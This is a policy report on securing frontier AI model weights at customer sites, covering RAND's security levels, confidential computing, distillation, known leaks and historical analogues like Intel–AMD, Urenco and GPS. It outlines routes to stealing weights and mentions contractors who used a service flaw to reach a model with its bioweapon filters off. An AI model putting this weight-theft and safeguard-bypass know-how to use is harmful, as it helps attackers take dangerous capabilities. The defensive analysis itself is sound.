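Google has publicly done the most to let customers run a proprietary frontier model outside its own data centres. When it announced that customers would be able to run Gemini 2.5 Pro in their own buildings, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called it the first proprietary frontier model available that way. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their latest models for such use. Google Cloud sells systems that range from a single server to hundreds of racks, and manages the infrastructure for the customer. According to StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* (2026), customers can also run Gemini in data centres that belong to Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company, which puts a third company's staff close to the weights.

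Meinhardt and colleagues' examples of air-gapped systems include Google systems that the company DNeX operates in Malaysia and Amazon's infrastructure for British intelligence agencies. Many such installations are classified, so outsiders cannot count the copies of any model on them. Meinhardt and colleagues also report doubts about whether some of these systems are fully isolated.

OpenAI's data-centre partnerships, the first major one with the United Arab Emirates, put its models on machines abroad, but the partner country cannot inspect or modify the underlying model. The Pentagon's agreements of May 2026 cover its own classified networks. Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere also license models for customers to run themselves. Unless the developer adds hardware protection, these customers have the files, and only the licence forbids copying them.

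| Arrangement | Who runs the machines | What keeps the customer from copying the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on a connected local system | Google, in a building that the customer or a host controls | Hardware protection and remote checks |
| Gemini on an air-gapped system | Cleared local staff | Hardware protection and the site's own rules |
| OpenAI models in a partner country | OpenAI and its local partners | OpenAI's control of the model |
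| Closed models on US classified networks | The developer, a cloud company or the government | Contracts and government security; details are mostly secret |
| Models licensed for self-hosting | The customer | The licence, plus any hardware protection |

### How a copy could get out

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed security specialists from government and the AI companies for its report on securing model weights (2024), the main study of this problem. Irregular, a firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. A model run at a customer's site faces most of the dangers it would face at the developer's, and some additional ones.

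Insiders are the hardest threat to guard against, because somebody has to maintain the machines. An engineer with legitimate access can do lasting damage, as A. Q. Khan did when he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut the number of people with access to the low tens, though others considered this unnecessary or impractical. If twenty sites held copies and each had five administrators, a hundred more people would have access.

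Intruders often get in through something trivial. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password storage company, which started with a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer. The program's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. An air gap blocks most such routes, but staff still have to carry in software updates, which an attacker can tamper with.

A thief inside the building may not need the network. Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes of compressed weights would fit on a portable drive.

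The host state can also use its laws to obtain a model. Meinhardt and colleagues describe French companies, such as S3NS, that run American cloud technology under French control to keep customers' data out of reach of American courts. Under the same arrangement, an American developer could have little say if the host government ordered local staff to hand over a model. An ally has reasons not to do this, including its hope of getting the next model, but they are weaker if it expects to lose access anyway.

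### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades defences by the strongest attacker they are likely to stop, and lists example measures for each level.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Example of an added measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay on servers, and the organisation tracks every copy |
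| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights stay on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

The levels are rough. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states.

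RAND identifies five settings in which a developer has to protect its weights: training, research, internal use, the service it offers to the public, and installation at another organisation. A developer that secures four of them perfectly can still lose the model through the fifth, because a thief needs only one copy.

Developers themselves do not rank very high on the scale. The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3, according to Faisal's summary of the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity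 Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts both below SL3. All three rely on one newspaper's anonymous sources, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* independently describes the leading companies as roughly at SL3.

The companies' own statements are vaguer. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an outside review of their claims, reports that Google DeepMind said it had implemented SL2 and that OpenAI did not specify which attackers it could stop. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. It recommends roughly SL4 security for models that could replace scarce experts in designing new biological weapons, but only as an industry-wide standard, which it says it can't commit to meeting alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasoning that a developer that held itself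 to such commitments might fall behind others that did not.

AI companies are working to improve their security. Under its safety roadmap, Anthropic aims to make its internal systems much more secure by July 2027, though it doubts that isolated networks are feasible within a year or two. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that AI companies are recruiting from US intelligence agencies.

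Given these ratings, requiring a host to protect weights about as well as the developer does is less demanding than it sounds. A defence ministry with a guarded, offline facility might do better than the developer, at least against theft over a network. A regional bank or a city hospital probably could not reach SL3. But even a well-defended ministry adds a second target, so the combined risk rises unless the developer gives up one of its own copies.

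Defences against the most capable states, known as SL5, are further away. RAND said in 2024 that they were not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a task force that includes AI companies' security staff, is meant to make them possible by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Its requirements include buildings shielded against electronic eavesdropping and two-person rules for anyone near the weights. Nobody can add these at short notice, so a government that asks for a local copy during a crisis will have to use whatever building it has.

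A physical limit on how fast data can leave, one of the draft's measures, suits a small backup site quite well. If a site could send out only 10 kilobytes a second, at about four bytes per token, it could produce 2,500 tokens a second, enough for fifty people to receive answers at the same time. Sending out 1.4 terabytes at that speed would take more than four years. A busy public service needs far more output, so such a limit protects it less. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits work in practice, and the limits don't stop someone from walking out with a drive.

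### Keeping the weights unreadable

Hardware-protected hosting, or confidential computing, is supposed to let a customer run a model without being able to read it. Designs differ, but the main steps are these:

1. The developer encrypts the weights before sending them to the site, and keeps the key.
2. When the machine starts, its processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
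3. A key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. It releases the key only if both are correct.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area and encrypts whatever it stores in ordinary memory. An administrator who copies that memory gets scrambled data.

Google Cloud uses both Intel's version of the remote check and virtual machines with encrypted memory for Gemini on connected local systems. If an administrator swaps in software that saves the weights to a disk, the software's fingerprint changes and the system doesn't receive the key.

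RAND's experts overwhelmingly considered confidential computing the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not ready for production. Products that use it have since appeared, though Thiergart and colleagues describe weaknesses that remain. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the AI chip depends on the computer's main processor to isolate its memory and check its code, so a flaw in the main processor can expose the model.

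Commercial products are also not designed to stop physical attacks. This matters much more in a customer's building than in the developer's, because the people with physical access may be the ones the developer wants to keep out. A host government could take a machine apart in a laboratory and spend months on it.

The third weakness is that an attacker may be able to combine approved operations that are harmless alone but together reveal the weights. The draft mentions two possible remedies: chips that check the whole sequence of tasks, and software that permits only combinations verified in advance. The chips exist as a research design.

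Hardware protection can also conflict with the reason for buying a backup. If the developer owns the key server, it can refuse to release the key the next time the machine restarts, and an order like the one in June 2026 might oblige it to refuse. The customer would then be unable to decrypt its copy of the weights. A key server on the customer's site avoids this, but it puts the key and the weights in the same building. Giving the key to an escrow agent in a third country is a compromise, if the agent can still approve the machine without the developer's help.

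Buyers should therefore ask whether a disconnected machine will still run the model after a restart. A system advertised as "runs on your premises" might work indefinitely without the developer, or it might stop working after the next power cut.

### The risk from many sites

Suppose each site has a 2 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a given year, independently of the others. With *n* sites, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98<sup>*n*</sup>. The last column of the table shows how secure each site would have to be to keep that chance at 2 per cent.

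| Sites | Chance of at least one theft in a year | Yearly risk per site that keeps the total at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.1% |

A developer that goes from one site to twenty must make each site about twenty times safer to keep its overall risk of theft the same. The 2 per cent figure is illustrative. Nobody has good data on how often weights are stolen, and SecurityWeek points out that a capable attacker can copy them without altering the original, so the owner may never know.

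The sites would probably run the same software on the same chips, so their risks are unlikely to be independent. Suppose half of each site's risk is local and the other half comes from a shared flaw, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of exposing all twenty sites at once. The chance of at least one theft then falls from 33 to about 19 per cent. For a given risk per site, shared risks make a first theft less likely, but when one does happen, several thieves may get copies.

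Differences in security between sites can matter more than the number of sites. If nineteen sites each have a risk of 0.1 per cent and one careless site has a risk of 5 per cent, the total risk is 6.8 per cent. Without the careless site, it is 1.9 per cent. A developer that cannot inspect its customers' security would do well to refuse the least convincing ones, even if it serves many others.

The danger is also limited in time, because a stolen model adds to it mainly until someone publishes an equally dangerous open one. If that takes six months, the chance of a theft from at least one of twenty sites in that period is about 18 per cent, at the original risk of 2 per cent per site per year. Installing each model a few months late would shorten the period further but make the backup weaker. This reasoning fails if open developers stop publishing their strongest models, because a stolen copy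 would then add to the danger for longer.

### Known leaks

By mid-2024, RAND knew of one irreversible leak of a leading model, and perhaps a second. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online. In January 2024, a Mistral model appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

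Both leaks came through people the developers trusted, and neither required sophisticated hacking. The Mistral case is the closest precedent for a backup copy on a customer's premises. But neither model was especially dangerous, and neither developer seems to have used anything like today's hardware protection. People also guard a file more carefully when they believe losing it could help someone attack a hospital.

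No developer appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading closed model. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a skilled thief may leave no trace.

Attackers have gained unauthorised access to closed models without taking the weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026 a group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes what may be the same breach. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's service, and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights.

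If the contractors had copied the weights instead, those 90 minutes would have made no difference. But Anthropic needed an outside tip to discover the problem, so it did not see everything even with central control.

### Distillation

A rival can also acquire much of a model's ability without stealing its weights, through distillation, which means training another model on a large number of the original's answers. The new model has different weights and is usually an imperfect copy, but the rival saves much of the cost of learning how to produce good answers.

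According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*, Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might produce in a few weeks. Developers can therefore easily get around a limit on each account, one of RAND's SL3 measures, by opening more accounts.

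In September 2026, American agencies made a broader accusation against six China-based companies, saying they had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic repeated its charge against Moonshot and DeepSeek the same month in a report on misuse. The accusers have an interest in explaining Chinese progress as copying, and the number of exchanges does not show how much they improved the rivals' models.

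Developers try to detect suspicious groups of accounts, restrict access by region and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training than the answer alone. Hiding the reasoning does not always work. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reports that the security company Xint found a flaw in how OpenAI's service condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

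Most of these defences don't work for an air-gapped copy, because the developer cannot see the requests. The customer, or a spy among its staff, could record answers for months. The output limit described above would delay theft of the weights by more than four years, but it would do little to prevent this recording. If an average exchange contains 2,000 tokens of answers, 16 million exchanges come to 32 billion tokens. A site sending out 2,500 tokens a second could produce that many in about five months.

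Fable's public filters keep most hacking content out of the answers a rival can collect, but a cyber-defence agency would want a local model with fewer refusals. That model's answers would be much better material for training an attacker's model. The developer could reduce this danger by having the machine keep tamper-proof logs and inspecting them regularly on site, though an agency that handles secrets may not let a foreign company's staff read its queries.

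## What second sourcing and technology transfer did in other industries

Buyers in other industries have long demanded backup suppliers, and governments have shared nuclear technology with countries that later used it for weapons. These cases differ in what was shared, who became more capable and whether the capability spread further. None closely matches model weights, which cost almost nothing to copy and work immediately for anyone with enough chips.

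### IBM, Intel and AMD

In 1981 IBM chose an Intel processor, the 8088, for its first personal computer and told Intel to license the design to other manufacturers. IBM wanted a reliable supply and lower prices, according to *How Intel Got Big* (Halfhill, 2009). Chip factories were unreliable in those years, and military buyers often made the same demand. Intel's licensees included AMD, Fujitsu and Harris.

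Intel also sought a partner and approached AMD, hoping to make its processor family the market standard, according to the California Supreme Court's ruling in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp.* (Werdegar, 1994). AMD gave up a partnership with another chipmaker, Zilog, to accept. Under their 1982 contract, each company could earn the right to make the other's products.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law Following "ICE" Module of Trial* (1994) describes two ways a second source could get a design. In a technology transfer, the original maker handed over a magnetic tape with the chip's detailed design, and the second source could start making the chip fairly quickly. In reverse engineering, the second source took a finished chip apart and worked out how to build a compatible one, which often took much longer.

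Intel soon regretted sharing its chip designs. Dave House, who ran its microprocessor business, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Marketing Oral History Panel* (2008) that Intel would spend heavily to develop the winning product and then "give it to our competitor!" Intel had only 30 per cent of the market for the 8088 and 65 per cent for a later chip, the 286. The next chip, the 386, cost more than $100 million to develop, and from 1984 Intel secretly planned not to share the design. AMD continued to expect it for about two years.

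Intel reassured buyers by making the 386 in several of its own factories, so that a fire at one would not stop supply. The Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor sole source decision oral history panel* (2008) calls this "internal second sourcing" and says chipmaking had become more reliable by then. Customers accepted the arrangement, and the industry largely stopped licensing second sources. But the extra factories could not protect customers from Intel's own decisions.

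AMD reverse-engineered the 386 and began selling its own version in 1991, more than five years after Intel introduced the original. An arbitrator blamed part of the delay on AMD's "inertia" but also found that Intel had acted in bad faith. He gave AMD a free licence to any Intel technology in its chip. According to Halfhill, AMD needed about 15 years after the partnership ended to design processors as good as Intel's. It then extended the design to 64 bits, and Intel had to adopt AMD's version.

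The licences gave AMD products and customers but little practice in designing processors. Halfhill points out that licensees did little or none of the design work, and AMD built up its design teams only after Intel stopped sharing its designs. If Intel had kept sharing them, AMD might have spent longer making chips that other companies had designed.

The ability to make compatible processors did not spread much further. In 2009, Taiwan's VIA had only 1 or 2 per cent of the market. Transmeta had left the business, and another start-up, Montalvo, had spent an estimated $74 million and closed before finishing a chip. AMD still had about 20 per cent, roughly its share as a licensee. A company needed a factory and legal rights to make these processors, whereas a person who downloads an open-weight model needs neither.

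The two companies also fought over a feature that AMD had agreed not to use. Some Intel chips contained circuitry that let engineers monitor the processor's internal state to find faults. A 1984 amendment let AMD leave this circuitry in its chips as long as it was not connected to the outside. AMD later connected three of the relevant pins on some chips to run a power-saving mode, and the court ruled that it had no right to use the feature in its version of Intel's 486. Intel could buy an AMD chip and examine it, but an AI developer has no similar way to check whether a customer with a private copy of its weights has removed the safeguards.

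### Why a monopolist may invite a rival

Intel's early willingness to share, which puzzled House, can be rational. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) considers a customer who has to spend money before a new product is useful, for example on writing software for a new processor. After that, a monopolist can raise the price. A customer who expects this may never buy.

Suppose a processor costs 40 to make and is worth 100 to a customer, who must first spend 30 on software for it. Once the customer has spent the 30, a sole supplier can charge up to 100 for the processor, which would leave the customer 30 worse off than if it had bought nothing. The customer therefore stays away, and the supplier earns nothing. If a second source would hold the price at 60, the customer comes out 10 ahead and buys. If the original supplier makes half the processors, it then earns 20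 on each of those.

Farrell and Gallini find that the monopolist gains from this commitment when the customer's set-up costs are large, but can usually earn just as much without it when those costs are small.

Their model is about prices, but the same reasoning applies to a customer who fears losing the product. A bank that has rebuilt its work around one AI model has paid a large set-up cost, and its supplier might win more such customers by giving them, in advance, a way to switch suppliers. A second source makes the promise believable because the monopolist cannot easily take the design back, but the difficulty of taking it back is also the reason not to hand over the weights of a dangerous AI model.

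A second-sourcing commitment covers only the technology that the monopolist has already shared. When Intel withheld the 386, AMD had only the designs of Intel's earlier processors. Similarly, a ministry that has stored an open model has no claim on the next version.

### Competing engines for fighter aircraft

The US Air Force got a second source of fighter engines without having one company copy another's design. In the 1970s its F-15 and F-16 fighters used Pratt & Whitney's F100 engine. The engine wore out quickly and could stall in a way that forced the pilot to shut it down and restart it in flight, which was especially dangerous in the single-engine F-16. The Air Force paid General Electric to develop an alternative, the F110, and also supported an improved F100. From 1983 the two companies competed for orders.

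GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007), testimony from the office that audits federal spending for Congress, gives the results for the first four years. Compared with the programme's original estimates, the Air Force saved nearly 30 per cent on buying engines, about 16 per cent on operating and supporting them, and about 21 per cent overall. These figures depend on how good the estimates were, because nobody could observe what Pratt & Whitney would have charged without a rival.

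*Thinking About an “Engine War”* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) emphasises that the Air Force wanted more reliable engines, and got them. Saving money was not the main purpose. Competition probably explains only part of the improvement, because both companies were making small changes to existing engines. *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) lists this low technical risk among the reasons for the programmes' success.

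The Navy tried the other kind of second sourcing when it hired Pratt & Whitney to build General Electric's F404 engine from General Electric's drawings. Officials told GAO that this made the contractors somewhat more responsive but gave them no reason to compete on design. A design flaw would also affect the engines from both factories, whereas two different engines are unlikely to develop the same problem at the same time.

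The Pentagon later reconsidered whether a second engine for the F-35 fighter was worth the money. GAO estimated that keeping two engines would add $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, or about 7 to 8 per cent, to a remaining cost of $53.4 billion. Competition would have to save more than that, 10.3 to 12.3 per cent, to break even, partly because the extra spending would come early and many of the savings decades later. The Pentagon's cost analysts put the break-even point at 25 per cent, and the Institute for Defense Analyses put it at 40 per cent for the purchase of the engines.

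The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Alternate Engine Program* reports that Congress provided about $2.5 billion for the second engine through fiscal year 2009. Congress stopped funding it in 2011. According to *The Next Great Engine War Was Not What You Thought It Was*, many officials thought that immediate budget pressure had outweighed the long-term benefits, while others considered a single producer the better strategy.

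The closest AI equivalent of the F100 and F110 engines is contracting with two closed developers, which protects the buyer from a flaw in either product. The Air Force had to pay to develop its alternative, but an AI buyer can already choose among several competing models. The engine case is less informative about a government cut-off, since both makers and the customer were American.

### From Atoms for Peace to A. Q. Khan

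In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, a policy that became known as Atoms for Peace. The United States and other suppliers trained foreign scientists, declassified research and exported small reactors. Recipients promised to use the help peacefully, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, later inspected many of their facilities.

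These promises were hard to enforce. Canada gave India a research reactor that began operating in 1960, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India made plutonium in the reactor and used that plutonium in a 1974 nuclear explosion that it described as peaceful.

The next leak began with a backup supplier of enriched uranium, which most power reactors need. Enriched uranium contains a higher share of the isotope that splits easily. In the 1960s Western countries depended mainly on the United States for it. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up their own enrichment company, Urenco, around 1970, partly to reduce that dependence. Its plants used centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes. The same centrifuges can make material for a bomb if the uranium passes through them enough times.

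A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco from 1972. When he returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975, he took centrifuge designs and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan was making weapons-grade uranium about a decade later. Khan's network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Kroenig, in *Exporting the Bomb*, dates Pakistan's transfers of nuclear technology from 1987 to 2002.

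Urenco is the closest historical match for the worry about backup AI. Three careful democracies wanted a more secure supply and built a sensitive technology in a new place, and a man with legitimate access stole the designs. The designs helped Pakistan build a bomb, but it might have succeeded without them, because it had strong reasons to want one after India's nuclear test and received nuclear aid from China in the 1980s.

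The designs alone were not enough either. Iran first enriched uranium to the level of reactor fuel in 2006, about 19 years after it began dealing with the network. Libya bought designs and thousands of components but had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Its engineers had to assemble machines that spin at very high speed and keep many of them running together, whereas someone who steals model weights gets a finished product.

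### Does civil nuclear help lead to weapons?

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann, Matthew Kroenig and Nicholas Miller have used the nuclear record to study whether peaceful nuclear help generally makes a country more likely to build weapons. They reached different answers, largely because they measured different things.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 agreements in which one country offered another civil nuclear help. Using statistical tests, he found that countries that received such help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, particularly if they also faced security threats. Civil projects train engineers and provide equipment, so a government that later feels threatened can expect a weapons programme to be cheaper and quicker.

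The number of agreements is a rough measure of help, because an agreement to sell a reactor would count the same as one to exchange students. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civil agreements as cover.

Kroenig studied a much narrower group of transfers, which he calls sensitive assistance. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Discussion*, the term covers state-sponsored transfers of weapon designs, weapons-grade material and plants for making such material. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) used new data on these transfers and found that they were an important influence on which countries acquired nuclear weapons. France, for example, gave Israel such help from 1959 to 1965. Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967, according to an essay also called *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2010).

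*Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) includes responses to Fuhrmann from Kroenig and three others. Kroenig argues that sensitive assistance raises the risk of proliferation but ordinary civil help does not. If he is right, a government could export power reactors fairly freely as long as it kept enrichment technology at home.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons than countries without them. He accepts that a power programme gives a country skills useful for building a weapon, but argues that it also creates two political obstacles to building one. Other countries watch the programme closely and are more likely to discover a secret weapons effort alongside it. The country also has more to lose from sanctions,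 because its power stations usually depend on foreign fuel, parts and services.

Fuhrmann and Miller could both be largely right. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, which counts as civil cooperation but is not a power programme. Israel built its weapons without having a nuclear power station. The disagreement between Fuhrmann and Kroenig is harder to settle with statistics, because only ten countries are known or believed to have built nuclear weapons, and coding two or three of them differently could change the result.

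Applied to AI, Kroenig's distinction supports controlling the few models that could do serious harm and trading the rest more freely. Fuhrmann's result suggests that training and equipment can add to the risk even if no dangerous model is transferred. Miller's mechanisms may be weaker for AI. A national AI programme that relies on imported chips is vulnerable to sanctions, but no international agency inspects it, and a ministry can keep running a stored model after its foreign suppliers leave.

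Kroenig also found that states tend to share sensitive nuclear technology when sharing would constrain an enemy, and to withhold it when sharing would threaten themselves. France could give its technology to Israel alone, but a government that encourages the open release of a dangerous model cannot choose who receives it, so its enemies get the model too. That ought to make governments more cautious about such releases, if they recognise the danger in time.

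### The IAEA's fuel bank

The IAEA's fuel bank was meant to give countries a secure supply of reactor fuel without their having to make it themselves. A country that could always buy enriched uranium would have less reason to build its own centrifuges. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered $50 million towards a reserve, and several governments contributed the rest. The IAEA's board approved the plan in 2010. The bank, in Kazakhstan, received its uranium in 2019.

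The IAEA's fuel bank holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. A country can buy from it if its normal supply has failed, it cannot find another, and it is in good standing with the IAEA's inspectors. The country does not have to give up enrichment. Many developing countries had suspected that the plan was a way to take away their right to enrich, and they would probably have blocked a bank with that condition.

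No country appears to have used the bank. The commercial market may work well, since several companies in different countries sell enriched uranium. The bank may also discourage suppliers from cutting anyone off. Without a supply emergency, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

The evidence that the fuel bank in Kazakhstan made national enrichment unnecessary is weak. The United Arab Emirates is the best-known country to renounce enrichment, but it did so in a 2009 agreement with the United States, before the bank existed. Cleary says in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* that Taiwan later accepted the same condition. Both countries got access to American nuclear technology in return and rely on American military support, which probably influenced their decisions more than a fuel reserve would have.

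Iran kept enriching uranium. Its leaders have often cited Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company in which the shah's government invested in the 1970s, and from which Iran never received uranium after the 1979 revolution. That history is also a convenient excuse for a programme that Iran concealed for years, and the bank came too late to affect the programme's start. But Iran could use Eurodif to argue that foreign supply was unreliable, and that argument was hard to rebut by offering a 90-tonne reserve.

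An AI version of the fuel bank would also aim to assure access, but it would be harder to build. The bank stores fuel, not the centrifuges that made it, and a country that buys the fuel cannot turn it into a bomb without enriching it further. Nobody can stockpile answers to questions that users have not asked yet, so an AI reserve would have to hold chips and a working model, which is the most sensitive part.

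### Encryption controls

Software is more like model weights than uranium is. For most of the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. American companies sold foreigners products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher used idle time on ordinary computers to break a message encrypted with such a key in eight days.

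Strong encryption spread despite American export rules. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. His supporters later printed its source code as a book, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages back into computers. Foreign companies sold encryption products without the American limits. The US government dropped most of the restrictions in 2000.

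Many websites still supported the weakened versions after the policy ended. In 2015 security researchers showed that attackers could force these sites to use the old export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break. Deliberately weakening a product for foreigners can also expose people at home, because they often use the same software.

As with model weights, nobody could recall PGP once people had copied it. But encryption was easier to reproduce, because the mathematics was public and a few good programmers could write a strong program from it, so export controls did little to delay its spread. Training a frontier model costs billions, which gives a government more influence over the first release of a dangerous model than it had over encryption, but about as little after the release. Strong encryption also mostly protects its users, so its spread did less harm than the spread of a model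 that can attack networks might do.

### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

The United States shares the Global Positioning System (GPS) only as a service. Anyone can receive its signals, but the US military controls the satellites. Until May 2000, the military deliberately made the public signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres, and it could also deny the signal in a particular region.

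China started work on its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, in 1994. According to Chinese accounts, missiles went astray during a crisis over Taiwan in 1996 because the United States had interfered with GPS, but the US government has not confirmed this. European governments approved Galileo in 2002, and its supporters argued that Europe should not depend on a foreign military for navigation. Galileo began offering services in 2016, and BeiDou reached worldwide coverage in 2020.

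The United States tried to reassure users before either the European or Chinese system was ready. It stopped degrading the GPS signal in 2000, and in 2007 it announced that it would buy future satellites without the ability to do so. Removing that ability from the hardware was a much stronger commitment than a policy of not using it. Europe and China kept building their own systems anyway. The United States could still jam GPS locally, and both also wanted the jobs, prestige and military benefits of having their own satellites.

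Ordinary users benefited because most phones now combine signals from several satellite navigation systems, so a fault in one matters less. The spread of the technology also harmed the United States militarily, because China can guide its missiles without American satellites.

GPS shows that keeping a technology at home does not by itself prevent proliferation. Europe and China had the money and engineers to build their own navigation systems without a copy of an American satellite, and doubts about GPS service helped persuade them to do so. The largest foreign customers of a closed AI developer could likewise build their own models, even if the developer never releases its weights.

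### Copies, know-how and new producers

In several of these cases, we can estimate how long it took a recipient or a cut-off customer to build something of its own.

| New producer | What it had from an earlier one | Time to its own capability |
|---|---|---|
| AMD, after losing access to the 386 | Licensed designs of earlier chips | More than 5 years to a compatible chip; about 15 to parity |
| India | A Canadian research reactor | 14 years to a nuclear explosion |
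| Pakistan | Stolen Urenco designs and supplier lists | About a decade to weapons-grade uranium |
| Iran | Designs and parts from Khan's network | About 19 years to fuel-grade uranium |
| Libya | Designs and parts from the same network | None; it gave up |
| European Union | The GPS signal | 14 years from approval to first services |

These delays offer little reassurance about misuse of weights. Libya failed because it had copies but lacked know-how, whereas a criminal needs much less know-how to run a capable open model. The delays are more relevant to who could train the next model, because weights do not reveal how the developer chose the training data or kept thousands of chips working together for months. A state that wants a succession of frontier models has to learn this through practice or hire people who already know. Staff and large computing clusters may therefore matter more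 than copies of finished models for a policy meant to prevent new producers.

Model weights are also harder to inspect than nuclear material. The IAEA can weigh uranium, seal containers and install cameras, and a missing tonne shows up in its accounts. An inspector who finds one copy of a model's weights in a ministry can't tell whether there is another on a drive in someone's home. Large clusters of chips are easier to find and count, because they need buildings, cooling and a lot of electricity. Inspection could therefore help detect the training of a new frontier model, while doing little about an existing one that has leaked.

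The cases also support the claim that unreliable suppliers create new producers, though less strongly than a list of examples suggests. AMD, Urenco, Galileo and BeiDou are famous because they succeeded, and customers who put up with an unreliable supplier left less of a record. About thirty countries run nuclear power stations, but fewer than half of them enrich uranium. Most countries never built a satellite navigation system, and those that did were mostly large or rich and had other reasons to build one.

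Reassurance about supply seems to work better before a customer has begun to build its own alternative. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment before it had a reactor running, whereas the American concessions on GPS came after China had started on BeiDou and Europe was planning Galileo. Two cases can't establish a rule, particularly as Europe and China were far more able to build their own systems. But they are a reason to negotiate assured access to AI soon, while government-funded national models are still well behind the leading ones.

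A country that started late in AI would also have to catch up with a faster-moving technology than Europe or Pakistan did. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If that continued for the five years a country might need to train its first competitive model, a leading model would cost between 32 and about 525 times as much as it did at the start. Few governments would pay that to replace a supplier they distrusted, so most would probably keep adapting open models.

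## How much protection a second supplier or local copy gives

A backup is worth its cost, and any risk from spreading weights, only if it works when the main supplier doesn't. AI supply can fail in four ways: a technical fault interrupts the service, the supplier refuses a customer or goes bankrupt, a government orders the supplier to stop, or a model has a flaw or bias that affects many users at once.

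| Failure | Second closed service | Access guarantee | Open model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical outage | Helps, unless both services share the cause | No help | Helps, if someone keeps it in working order |
| Refusal or bankruptcy | Helps | Helps with refusal; bankruptcy needs escrow | Helps |
| Government order | Helps if the order leaves the second company alone | Helps if the government keeps its word | Helps, for copies already stored |
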